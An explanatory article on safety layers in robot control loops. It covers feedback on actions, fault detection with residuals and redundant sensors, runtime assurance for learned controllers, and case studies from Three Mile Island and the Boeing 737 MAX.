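# Safety constraints in robot control loops: feedback for every action, and vetoes on harmful actions and conflicting goals

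## What is a sensor-actuator control loop, and what does a safety layer add?

A sensor-actuator control loop is a cycle in which an automatic machine measures its situation, chooses a command, acts on the world and measures again. Sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners and pressure gauges, take the measurements. Actuators, such as motors, brakes, valves and grippers, carry out the commands. Household thermostats, cruise control, autopilots and robots all use such loops. A safety layer is a separate part of the machine that can block, change or replace the commands or goals of the controller that carries out the task. Engineers add one because a moving machine can injure people, and because the controller that does a task best is often too complicated for anyone to check in full.

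Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels in a warehouse. Two motors drive its wheels, a brake holds it still, a short arm with a gripper moves parcels between its deck and the shelves, and one battery powers everything. It has three standing goals: deliver the parcel, recharge before the battery runs flat, and keep clear of people. The robot shares its aisles with the people who pick the orders, so it can't be isolated behind physical barriers, which *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) gives as the classical approach to autonomous machines near workers. Its protection has to move with it instead. The same paper reviews an earlier system that surrounds each robot with fields graded green, yellow and red, which determine how the robot behaves.

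### Once round the loop

Suppose the robot is ten metres from its shelf with a parcel on its deck. The laser scanner measures distances to nearby surfaces, the camera supplies images, counters on the wheels measure how far each has turned, and a gauge reads the battery. None of these readings directly gives the robot's position on the warehouse map. They also arrive at different rates and with different delays, so software has to align them in time and combine them with a model of how the robot moves. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robots, covers this process at length. The result is the state estimate, an approximate description of the robot and its surroundings at the current moment. It can include where the robot is, how fast it is going, and whether somebody is standing four metres ahead.

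The controller uses the estimate and the goal to compute a command, such as "wheels forward at 1 m/s". The motors turn and the robot moves, but a wheel may slip, or the person ahead may step backwards. The sensors then measure the changed scene, and the cycle repeats, usually many times a second. Engineers call the path from an action's result back to the controller the feedback channel.

A controller that carries out its commands without consulting new measurements works in open loop. To cover the ten metres at 1 m/s, it would run the motors for ten seconds and stop. If the wheels slip by 5 per cent on a dusty floor, the robot halts half a metre short, and the arm reaches for a shelf that is not there. A closed-loop controller corrects itself from new measurements. A very simple one sets the speed v in proportion to the distance d still to go:

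v = k · d, up to a maximum of 1 m/s.

With k = 0.5 per second, the robot drives at full speed until two metres remain, then slows to 0.5 m/s at one metre and 0.05 m/s at ten centimetres. Wheel slip now delays the robot slightly but barely affects its accuracy, as long as d comes from measuring the distance to the shelf rather than counting wheel turns.

The controller works only from its estimate, which can be wrong. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) call this estimate the process model. They trace many unsafe actions to a mismatch between the model and reality, for example when a car is in reverse but the controller's model has it in park. Missing or late feedback can cause this mismatch and lead to damage even if no part has failed first. Pilots in one flight simulator kept breaking the brake pedals,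 which did not happen in the real aircraft. The real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this cue, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary.

Every control loop has some delay, and Gao and colleagues distinguish two easily confused measures of it. Latency is the time from an observation until the command computed from it is ready. Observation age is the time from the observation until the robot starts to carry out that command, so it also includes any waiting. Suppose a command is ready 0.2 seconds after the camera takes an image and reaches the motors 0.1 seconds later. Latency is then 0.2 seconds and observation age is 0.3 seconds. If the robot and a worker are approaching each other at 1.5 m/s each, the gap between them shrinks by 0.9 metres in that 0.3 seconds. A faster processor would reduce the latency but not the 0.1-second wait.

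### When the controller is a learned model

The controller in this loop may be one line of arithmetic, like the rule for v above. It may also be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large learned model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) gives the usual formal picture. At time t the model receives a state s(t), which consists of the instruction l and an observation o(t), typically camera images and the robot's own joint angles. It then draws an action a(t) from a learned probability distribution:

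a(t) ~ π(· | s(t)) ≈ ρ(· | s(t)).

π is the model and ρ is the distribution of actions in a set of demonstrations. The action is typically a high-level command, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward, which lower-level controllers convert into motor torques. Training pushes π towards ρ but does not enforce any safety rule while the robot is running, and the paper concludes that even a well-trained VLA cannot guarantee safe execution. For example, if nobody in the demonstrations steps out from behind a pallet, the model has no example of how to respond when somebody does.

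*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) traces vision-language-action models (VLAs) from RT-2, which showed that training on web images and text carries over to robot control, through the openly released OpenVLA to π0, which runs on single-arm, two-arm and mobile robots. It argues that VLAs have no representation of what their actions will lead to and no mechanism for declining to act. This may be a little too strong, since a model can learn to stop by copying demonstrations that include stopping, but nothing ensures that it will stop when it should. Either way, the paper seems right to conclude that a VLA's output should be treated as a proposal, and that something else should decide whether the robot carries it out.

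### Hazards, constraints and safe states

A safety layer needs a statement of what to prevent. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* starts with losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A safety constraint is roughly the negation of a hazard. For a delivery robot, one hazard is "the robot is nearer to a person than its stopping distance", and the matching constraint is "the robot must stay further from every person than its stopping distance". Leveson and Thomas insist that "brake failure" does not belong on a list of hazards, because it is only a possible cause of one. The distance constraint applies whether the cause is a worn brake, a wet floor, a stale camera image or something nobody thought to list.

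A safe state is a condition the machine can stay in without causing harm, and which conditions qualify depends heavily on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety layers, contrasts a ground vehicle, which can stop in a safe place, with a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air and needs something like a circle to loiter in. Spacecraft can use a safe orbit.

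The fallback is what the machine does when the safety layer refuses a command, and it should lead to a safe state. For the delivery robot, the obvious fallback is to brake. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1, which Gao and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power from the actuators at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. Category 2 halts it and leaves the power on. The choice matters if the robot is holding a parcel in a raised arm, because an arm without power may drop its load.

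### From the interlocked guard to the safety layer

The simplest safety layer is an interlock, which can work without software. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes the standard version in its *Machine Guarding eTool* as a guard over dangerous moving parts. When someone opens or removes the guard, the power shuts off or disengages, the parts stop, and the machine cannot start until the guard is back in place. Putting the guard back should not restart the machine by itself.

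On the delivery robot, this could be a hinged panel over the drive belts, with a switch that cuts the current to the motors when the panel is open. If the task controller commands 1 m/s while the panel is open, the robot does not move. This works the same way whether the controller is one line of arithmetic or a VLA with billions of parameters, and an inspector can test it in a minute by opening the panel. The main weakness is that people can bypass it. OSHA's *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (2007) notes that some interlocked guards are easy to defeat, and that workers may override a safeguard that gets in the way of the job.

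A safety layer for a robot among people has to take account of much more than one switch, but it sits in the same place, between the task controller and the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues write the task controller's output as u_des, the desired command, and the safety layer's output as u_act, the command that reaches the actuators. The layer takes in u_des and the state x. Its first objective is to keep the machine within its safety constraints, and its second, subject to the first, is to keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. Most of the time the layer leaves the command unchanged. When the delivery robot's controller commands 1 m/s with a worker close in front, the layer might reduce the speed to 0.3 m/s, or it might reject the command altogether and brake, which is called a veto.

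A safety layer vetoes harmful actions, confirms that actions took effect, and settles conflicts between goals. To confirm an action, it checks sensor feedback, such as whether the robot slowed down after a command to brake or whether the gripper holds a parcel after closing. Gao and colleagues use the standing example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup to show that a command can fail to produce its intended outcome. The layer handles conflicting goals earlier, before there is any motor command to check. If the battery is at 8 per cent and two deliveries are waiting, it must ensure that the robot recharges first, and that a person in the aisle takes precedence over both recharging and deliveries. Engineers call the rule that settles such conflicts arbitration. The three jobs depend on one another, since a veto that orders the brake on does little good if nobody finds out that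 the brake did not grip.

### Why designers keep it separate

The main argument against building all this into the task controller is that testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation rule that the worst failures must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n; Gao and colleagues calculate a bound of 5.8 per cent after 50 clean trials. If each hour counts as a trial, establishing a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion hours without a failure. Even one in a million takes three million hours, or more than three years of continuous running for a hundred robots. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developers retrain the model.

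Designers look for a part small enough to verify by analysis, and arrange the system so that safety depends on that part. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". He explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they restrict it to rearranging items, so that it cannot add, delete or alter any, and then check that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. For a list of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program (bubble sort) may need 499,500.

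Sha says the analogy is imperfect, because a steering command often can't be checked for correctness the way a sorted list can. But one can check whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could still recover. The Boeing 777 has two software flight controllers. The primary one is sophisticated and was written for that aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older one can handle.

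The backup can be far less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. The delivery robot's backup only has to stop the robot, which it can do without finding the shelf or recognising a parcel.

Separating the safety layer from the task controller also helps developers who use learned models, which change often. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. If that argument rests on the safety layer alone, developers can retrain or replace the model without making the argument again. The unverified task controller, as Hobbs and colleagues use the term, can also be a person. They describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive, and its automatic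 ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The extent to which the safety argument is independent of the model is less settled than the architecture's popularity suggests. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had precisely stated the conditions for this independence, and that one widely used certification pattern violates them. Sha's own conditions are already demanding: faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

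Shared equipment can easily break these conditions. If the delivery robot's task controller and its safety layer both get the positions of people from one camera, a smeared lens gives both of them bad data. Gao and colleagues give similar warnings about shared memory, power and scheduling. *Certified Control* (2021), a design for self-driving cars, requires the main controller to submit evidence that its proposed action is safe, and the monitor checks that evidence instead of interpreting the scene itself. A sound safety layer does not remove the need for a good task controller. Hobbs and colleagues present their layer as a way to increase confidence in safety, and still expect designers to have some confidence in the task controller before they rely on it.

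## Why should every action have feedback, and what must it measure?

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and for more than two hours the operators believed it was closed. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. It opened as it should when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell, so cooling water kept escaping. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was still open.

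Emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were used to holding the pressurizer at a specified level and feared that the whole system was filling with water, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was a poor guide to how much water was covering the reactor core. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps, so the light was one of several causes.

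The operators at Three Mile Island could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve on the same pipe, called a block valve, if they had known that the relief valve was open. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant. Operators there closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, with no serious consequences, though the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power.

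One item in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) action plan of May 1980 called for plants to show the positions of their relief and safety valves in the control room, according to the NRC's *Task II.D*. The NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the corresponding federal rule as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position". The word "direct" is important because the light at Three Mile Island had indicated the valve's position only indirectly.

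### Command, movement and effect

Feedback on an action can confirm that the controller sent the command, that the actuator moved, or that the movement had the intended effect. The light at Three Mile Island confirmed only the command, and a sensor on the valve's moving parts would have confirmed the movement. Confirming that coolant had stopped escaping, which was the intended effect, requires measuring the flow itself. A February 1980 report by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes one way to do this. Sensors similar to microphones, fixed to the outside of the valve or to nearby piping, pick up the noise of flowing steam, which is much louder than the background noise they pick up when the valve is tightly shut.

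The delivery robot's gripper shows how much each kind of feedback can miss. Suppose it has to lift a 2 kg parcel that is 6 centimetres wide, and its fingers start 10 centimetres apart.

Command feedback is a message from the gripper's electronics confirming that the instruction "close" has arrived. It catches a broken data link or a crashed program but not a jammed motor or a stripped gear, so a controller that relied on it alone might raise the arm with the fingers still open.

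Movement feedback comes from a sensor that measures the gap between the fingers. If the gap stays at 10 centimetres, the fingers have jammed. If it falls to zero, they have closed on empty air, which a "fingers closed" switch would report as a success. A gap of 6 centimetres means that something of the right width is holding the fingers apart. But it could be the parcel next to the intended one, and even with the right parcel the grip may be too weak to lift it.

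Effect feedback has to show that the robot is holding the parcel. A force sensor in the wrist can do this by measuring the extra load when the arm lifts:

F = m · (g + a),

where m is the parcel's mass, g is 9.8 m/s² and a is the arm's upward acceleration. With the arm still, the load is 2 × 9.8 = 19.6 newtons. The controller has to keep checking, since a parcel that was secure at the shelf can slip a few seconds later. It also has to allow for the arm's own motion. If the arm accelerates downwards at 2 m/s², the load falls to 15.6 newtons, and a controller that treats anything under 16 newtons as a dropped parcel will raise a false alarm.

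Effect feedback matters most for safety, but the other two kinds help to explain a failure. If the wrist registers no extra load, the gap between the fingers shows whether they closed on air, in which case the robot should try again, or never moved, in which case it should call a technician. The intended effect can also be present when the actuator has done nothing. If the robot is already standing on a level floor when the safety layer orders the brake on, its speed is zero whether or not the brake grips. A brake fault then shows up only when the robot stops on a ramp and rolls. To detect the fault sooner, the robot needs a sensor on the brake or a short test in which the motors push against the brake.

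After the accident, the NRC also required effect feedback. Plant owners had to provide an unambiguous indication that the core was not getting enough cooling. The indication had to work for different causes of poor cooling, and unrelated phenomena must not set it off. It also had to give advance warning and cover the full range from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. The range mattered because several instruments had gone off scale during the accident. Owners could add new sensors or combine existing measurements.

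These criteria apply beyond reactors. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had very sensitive sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that its software could shut off the descent engines at once. Leveson and Thomas recount that unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals, and that the software accepted one and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The designers had chosen the right effect to measure, but an unrelated event could produce the same reading.

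### Working back from the job to the sensor

Nancy Leveson, the handbook's first author, gives four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to observe its state. The operators at Three Mile Island had the goal of keeping the core cool, and they could act through the block valve and the pumps. But they could not directly observe whether the relief valve was open, so their model of the plant had it closed. They based their later decisions on that model and on a misleading water level.

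STPA, the handbook's method of hazard analysis, uses the same ideas to decide which sensors a machine needs. The analyst starts with a controller's responsibilities, asks what it must know to carry out each one, and then asks what measurement could tell it. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate this on the unit that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes:

| Responsibility | What the unit must know | Feedback |
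|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew asks | The crew is asking for braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds and the inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's own motion |
| Brake automatically after landing or a rejected take-off | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has rejected the take-off | Weight on the wheels; angle of the throttle lever |

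The skid entry shows why it helps to start from what the controller must know. One can describe a skid by the slip ratio

s = (v − w) / v,

where v is the aircraft's speed over the ground and w is the speed of the tyre's surface. At v = 60 m/s and w = 45 m/s, the slip is 0.25. If the wheel locks completely, w is zero and the slip is 1. A wheel-speed sensor also reads zero when the aircraft is parked, so the unit needs a separate measurement of the aircraft's motion to tell the two situations apart. An engineer who simply fitted one sensor to each brake could easily miss this. The delivery robot has the same problem on a wet floor, where its wheel counters can read zero while the laser scanner shows that it is still sliding towards a shelf.

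The table's last entry is less reassuring, because weight on the wheels is only a sign that an aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft by directing engine thrust forwards. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. Engineers can use STPA to identify which measurement a controller needs, but someone still has to check whether a proposed sensor will supply it in bad conditions.

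Each controller needs its own analysis. In the handbook's example, the crew must monitor the brake unit and switch it off if it malfunctions, so they need feedback about both its faults and the braking.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The next step in STPA is to ask how each command could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, shown here with their aircraft brake and with the delivery robot:

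| How the command is unsafe | Aircraft brake | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No automatic braking after landing | No braking when a worker steps into the aisle |
| The controller gives it | Braking during a normal take-off | The gripper opens while the arm holds a parcel above a worker |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The gripper opens before the parcel is resting on the shelf |
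| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The gripper keeps squeezing after it has caught a worker's sleeve |

They describe the four categories as provably complete, although a command the controller gives can be unsafe in several ways. It may be wrong for the situation at any strength, or it may be too weak, too strong, or in the wrong direction. For example, uneven braking can turn an aircraft off the runway.

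Whether a command is unsafe always depends on its context. Braking is the brake unit's normal function, but it is unsafe "during a normal takeoff". Leveson and Thomas insist that the context should describe the true state of the world, not what the controller believes. Each context therefore also identifies something the controller must be able to observe. If opening the gripper is unsafe until the parcel is resting on the shelf, the robot needs a measurement that shows whether the shelf is carrying the parcel's weight. The wrist sensor can provide this, since its load drops from 19.6 newtons to nearly zero as the parcel settles.

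The four categories cover only the commands themselves. A command can be correct and on time and still have no effect, and the handbook covers this separately, in its analysis of the causes of losses. Three Mile Island involved both an unsafe command and a safe one that had no effect. The relief valve did not close when it was signaled to, although the command was safe. Cutting back the emergency pumps was unsafe, but it took effect as the operators intended, and a sensor confirming the lower flow would not have shown them the mistake.

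### Does every actuator need its own sensor?

Leveson and Thomas say that a control path will typically have a parallel feedback path, "but not always", which is less strict than requiring a separate sensor for every actuator. In one of their examples, a controller acts on one process and monitors the effect on another.

The best argument for the strict rule is that it doesn't depend on predicting which actuator will matter. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that before 1979 the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and given too little attention to small leaks like the one through the relief valve. An analyst who shared those priorities could easily have judged a valve-position sensor unnecessary, but the strict rule would have required one. The rule is also easy to audit, because an inspector can check that each actuator on a list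 has a sensor. And it helps to find faults, since a sensor on the failed part narrows the search.

One sensor can nevertheless check several actuators. The delivery robot's laser scanner measures both its forward speed v and its rate of turn ω (positive to the left). If the wheels are a distance b apart, the speeds over the floor at the two wheels are

left = v − ω · b/2 and right = v + ω · b/2.

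Suppose b is 0.5 metres and the controller has commanded both wheels to run at 1 m/s. The scanner shows the robot moving at 0.9 m/s and turning right at 0.4 radians per second, so ω is −0.4. The left side is therefore moving at 1.0 m/s and the right side at only 0.8 m/s. The controller can detect a problem on the right without a sensor on either motor. These figures don't show whether the motor is weak, the tyre is slipping or the brake is dragging. Finding out would require another measurement, such as the wheel's own speed. The cause may not matter for the immediate decision to slow down. However, a dirty scanner would remove the check on both motors at once.

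Operators or software can also infer an actuator's state from its effects. The BWR Owners' Group, which represents owners of boiling-water reactors, used this argument in *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (December 2004) to ask the NRC to drop the requirement for separate valve monitors. Boiling-water reactors differ in design from Three Mile Island's pressurized-water reactor. The group argued that a relief valve that sticks open in a boiling-water reactor causes only a mild loss of pressure. The released steam heats a pool of water, and the operators respond to the pool's temperature. Plants already measured that temperature and the reactor pressure with higher-grade instruments than the valve monitors, and most also had temperature sensors in the valves' discharge pipes.

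The owners had an interest in the outcome. One plant had spent more than $2.5 million on a new monitoring system, and another had paid $300,000 plus 640 hours of labour for a like-for-like replacement. Their claim that the monitors had "no identified safety benefits" is also weaker than it sounds, because the group's members reported that their risk assessments did not include the monitors, so nobody could calculate a benefit. Some plants found the monitors useful for reviewing how the valves had behaved after a shutdown and planned to keep them. Still, the engineering argument seems sound for a reactor in which the operators' correct response depends on the pool rather than the valve. The group accepted that in a pressurized-water reactor, a stuck valve can affect core cooling and the operators' response.

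Indirect evidence of an action's effect helps only if a person or program interprets it. The operators at Three Mile Island had other evidence of the leak, but more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. A design that relies on inferring an effect from several measurements should specify who or what will combine them and how quickly.

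Every extra sensor can also fail and cause a needless stop. In the 1990s, according to the BWR Owners' Group, plants repeatedly asked the NRC for permission to keep running when their valve monitors broke, because their licences would otherwise have required them to shut down. The NRC granted many of these requests, and later standard licence terms removed the shutdown requirement. If a robot has ten sensors that can each stop it, and each gives one false alarm in 1,000 hours of running, the robot stops needlessly about every 100 hours. A fleet of 100 such robots has about one needless stop an hour, and the staff may soon start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

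The strict rule is therefore a good starting point, but it should allow exceptions. For each action whose failure could cause a hazard, the designer must provide a measurement that would differ if the action failed. That measurement may come from a sensor on the actuator, a sensor shared with other actuators, or a calculation from several readings. Anyone who leaves an actuator without its own sensor should have to explain what replaces it.

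### When feedback comes too late

Even perfect feedback prevents harm only if there is time to use it:

detection time + response time < time until harm.

At Three Mile Island the leak went on for more than two hours, so a correct reading within the first few minutes would have been valuable. A parcel falling from 1.8 metres leaves much less time, because it reaches the floor in √(2 × 1.8 / 9.8), or about 0.6 seconds. If the robot detects the drop in 0.1 seconds but its arm needs a full second to get underneath, the arm will arrive too late to save the parcel or anyone below it, even though the feedback was accurate.

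Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired what should have been a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's path, and the software, which was designed to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases, substituted a live one. A sensor could have correctly confirmed the launch, but only after it was too late. The pilot needed to know before firing which missile the software had selected.

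Feedback from one action can often be used in the check before the next. The delivery robot lowers its parcel onto the shelf and waits for the wrist load to fall close to zero before opening its fingers. It can also open them by a millimetre first and close them again if the parcel slips. If the parcel falls anyway, feedback lets the robot stop before driving over it, call for help and avoid recording the delivery as complete.

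## How can a controller tell that an action failed or a sensor is wrong?

Feedback helps only if the controller can tell a good reading from a bad one. The usual method is to predict what a sensor should read and compare that with what it does read. Engineers call the difference the residual:

r = measured value − predicted value.

If the size of r exceeds a set limit, the action has failed, the sensor is wrong or the prediction was bad. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1.2 m/s when the safety layer triggers the brake, which should reduce its speed by 1.6 m/s every second. After a quarter of a second, the laser scanner should show 1.2 − 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.8 m/s. If the brake does not grip, the measured speed stays near 1.2 m/s, and the residual passes a limit of 0.15 m/s after about a tenth of a second. The robot may then still have time to slow down with its motors. Some failure detectors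 for learned models also compare predictions with outcomes.

### Why two readings reveal a fault and a third locates it

The prediction can also come from a second sensor. Suppose the robot's wheel counters report 1.2 m/s while the laser scanner shows no motion. The residual of 1.2 m/s shows that something is wrong, but not what. The robot may have run up against a pallet with its wheels spinning, or it may really be moving at 1.2 m/s while a fault makes the scanner repeat an old scan. The scanner could also miss real motion in a long aisle with smooth walls, because successive scans would look almost identical.

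A third sensor can resolve the disagreement. If the robot had gone from rest to 1.2 m/s in the last two seconds, its accelerometer should have recorded an average of 0.6 m/s². A reading close to zero supports the scanner and suggests that the wheels are slipping. The wheel counters may still be working correctly, since the wheels are turning, and the controller's mistake is to assume that this turning moves the robot.

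When three sensors measure the same quantity, the controller can take the middle value. If the wheels give 1.20 m/s, a camera pointed at the floor gives 1.17 and the scanner gives 0, the middle value is 1.17. The average would be 0.79, which is wrong whichever sensor is at fault. As long as only one of the three is wrong, the middle value either is a good reading or lies between two good ones. The method fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way, because the middle value is then one of the bad readings.

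Spare sensors cost money and take up space, so engineers often use a model instead. If the robot and its load weigh 100 kg, accelerating at 0.6 m/s² takes 100 × 0.6 = 60 newtons, plus a little for friction. The controller can estimate the actual force from the current in the motors. If that force is only 10 newtons, the robot cannot have been accelerating at the rate measured at the wheels, so the controller can reject the wheel reading without needing a third speed sensor.

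However, the model's predictions can be wrong if its assumptions are. An unrecorded parcel or a sloping floor changes the force, for example. Errors can also build up over time. An accelerometer that reads 0.05 m/s² too high adds 0.15 m/s to the calculated speed every three seconds, so the calculated speed can settle a disagreement between sensors over the last few seconds but not over the last minute.

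### Late readings, stopped programs and separate monitors

An old reading can mislead the controller even if it was accurate when taken. Each reading should therefore carry the time the sensor took it, and the controller should reject readings older than a set limit. The sensor should supply this time, because a faulty program might put a new time on an old reading. Many identical readings in a row are another warning sign, because noise usually makes real measurements vary.

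Actions need time limits too. If the gripper normally closes in half a second, the controller can treat it as jammed if the fingers have not moved or are still moving after one second. Without a limit, a program that waits for the message "closed" may wait forever.

The controller itself may also stop working. A watchdog timer is a countdown, usually in separate circuitry, that the program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. With a 50-millisecond countdown, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s can travel 6 centimetres before the watchdog acts. If a minor routine resets the countdown by itself, it may keep doing so after the main control routine has frozen, so the program should reset the countdown only after every essential routine has finished its work.

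A watchdog detects a program that has stopped, but not one that keeps running and issues bad commands. To detect bad commands, engineers use a monitor-actuator pair, which consists of two computers. The "actuator" is the computer that calculates the command, not the motor that carries it out. The monitor checks whether the command is reasonable and forces the machine into a safe state if it is not.

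The monitor must run on separate hardware and be able to act without the main computer's help. On the delivery robot, the monitor could hold closed a relay that powers the drive motors and keeps a spring-loaded brake released. If the monitor finds a fault or loses power, the relay opens and the robot stops. The monitor should not rely on sending a stop message to the main computer, because the main computer may be the part that has failed. For the same reason, the main computer should not be able to switch the monitor off.

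### False alarms and delay

Every residual test needs a limit, and a tight limit catches small faults at the price of false alarms. Suppose the noise in the robot's speed residual follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. A limit of 0.15 m/s is then three standard deviations, and a healthy reading breaches it, in one direction or the other, with probability

p = 0.0027.

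At that rate, a controller that makes 100 independent checks a second raises 100 × 0.0027 = 0.27 false alarms a second, or about one every 4 seconds. This is too often for the robot to make much progress down an aisle.

The controller can instead wait for three breaches in a row. The probability that three given checks all breach the limit by chance is p³, or about 2 in 100 million, so a robot running continuously would have a false alarm about once every six days. A fleet of 100 would have one about every hour and a half. The two extra checks take 20 milliseconds, during which the robot moves 2.4 centimetres. Requiring a fourth breach would reduce false alarms to about one per robot every six years, but would add another 10 milliseconds.

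The delay of 20 milliseconds applies only to large faults, though. When a sensor's error is close to the limit, noise keeps pushing individual readings back inside it, and three breaches in a row take much longer to occur. The alternative is to raise the limit to 0.28 m/s and act on a single breach, which gives a similar rate of false alarms. The average times to an alarm are as follows:

| Constant error in the reading | One breach of 0.15 m/s | Three breaches of 0.15 m/s in a row | One breach of 0.28 m/s |
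|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 4 seconds | 6 days | 5 days |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.06 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| 0.15 m/s | 0.02 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.01 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.015 seconds |

Waiting for three breaches takes slightly longer to detect the largest error but far less time to detect the smaller ones, so it is usually the better choice here. An error of 0.10 m/s may not matter much, and the safety layer can allow for it by keeping a wider margin around people.

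These figures assume that the checks are independent. If the wheels cross a rough joint in the floor and the readings are disturbed for 50 milliseconds, five checks in a row may breach the limit. False alarms would then be much more common than once in six days. Engineers therefore need to measure the noise on the real floor before they choose the rule. Some use a counter that goes up with each breach and down with each normal reading, and raise the alarm when it reaches a set total. An occasional normal reading during a real fault then delays the alarm only slightly.

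### Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors, one of them unused

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on either side of the nose that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, software called MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS read only one of the two sensors on any one flight.

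According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry, engineers had fitted a replacement sensor on the left side the day before. It read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The two sensors disagreed by this amount from the take-off run until the end of the recording. MCAS used the left sensor and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in under six minutes. The captain kept raising the nose with switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, which could act again after five seconds. By the end, holding the nose up took more than 100 pounds of force on the control column.

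Comparing the two sensors would have caught the fault before the aircraft left the ground. The 737 MAX was meant to display a warning when their readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. The warning would not have stopped MCAS, but KNKT found that its absence made the fault harder for pilots and engineers to diagnose. The crew of the previous flight had encountered the same fault, switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely, but their written report left out much of what had happened.

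MCAS lacked the comparison because Boeing's safety analysis had rated unintended MCAS movement as "major", a category that did not require redundant sensors or the more rigorous methods of failure analysis. In giving this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The pilots of flight 610 faced several alarms at once and did not know that MCAS existed, because neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned it.

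On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed after MCAS again acted on a false angle, killing all 157 people on board. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. A bird strike and a calibration error have so little in common that a designer might easily have thought of one and missed the other, but a test on the readings covers both.

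The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, says the corrected software compares the two angles and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. With only two sensors, the software can't identify the faulty one, but it doesn't need to, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. MCAS gives the control column the required feel in unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

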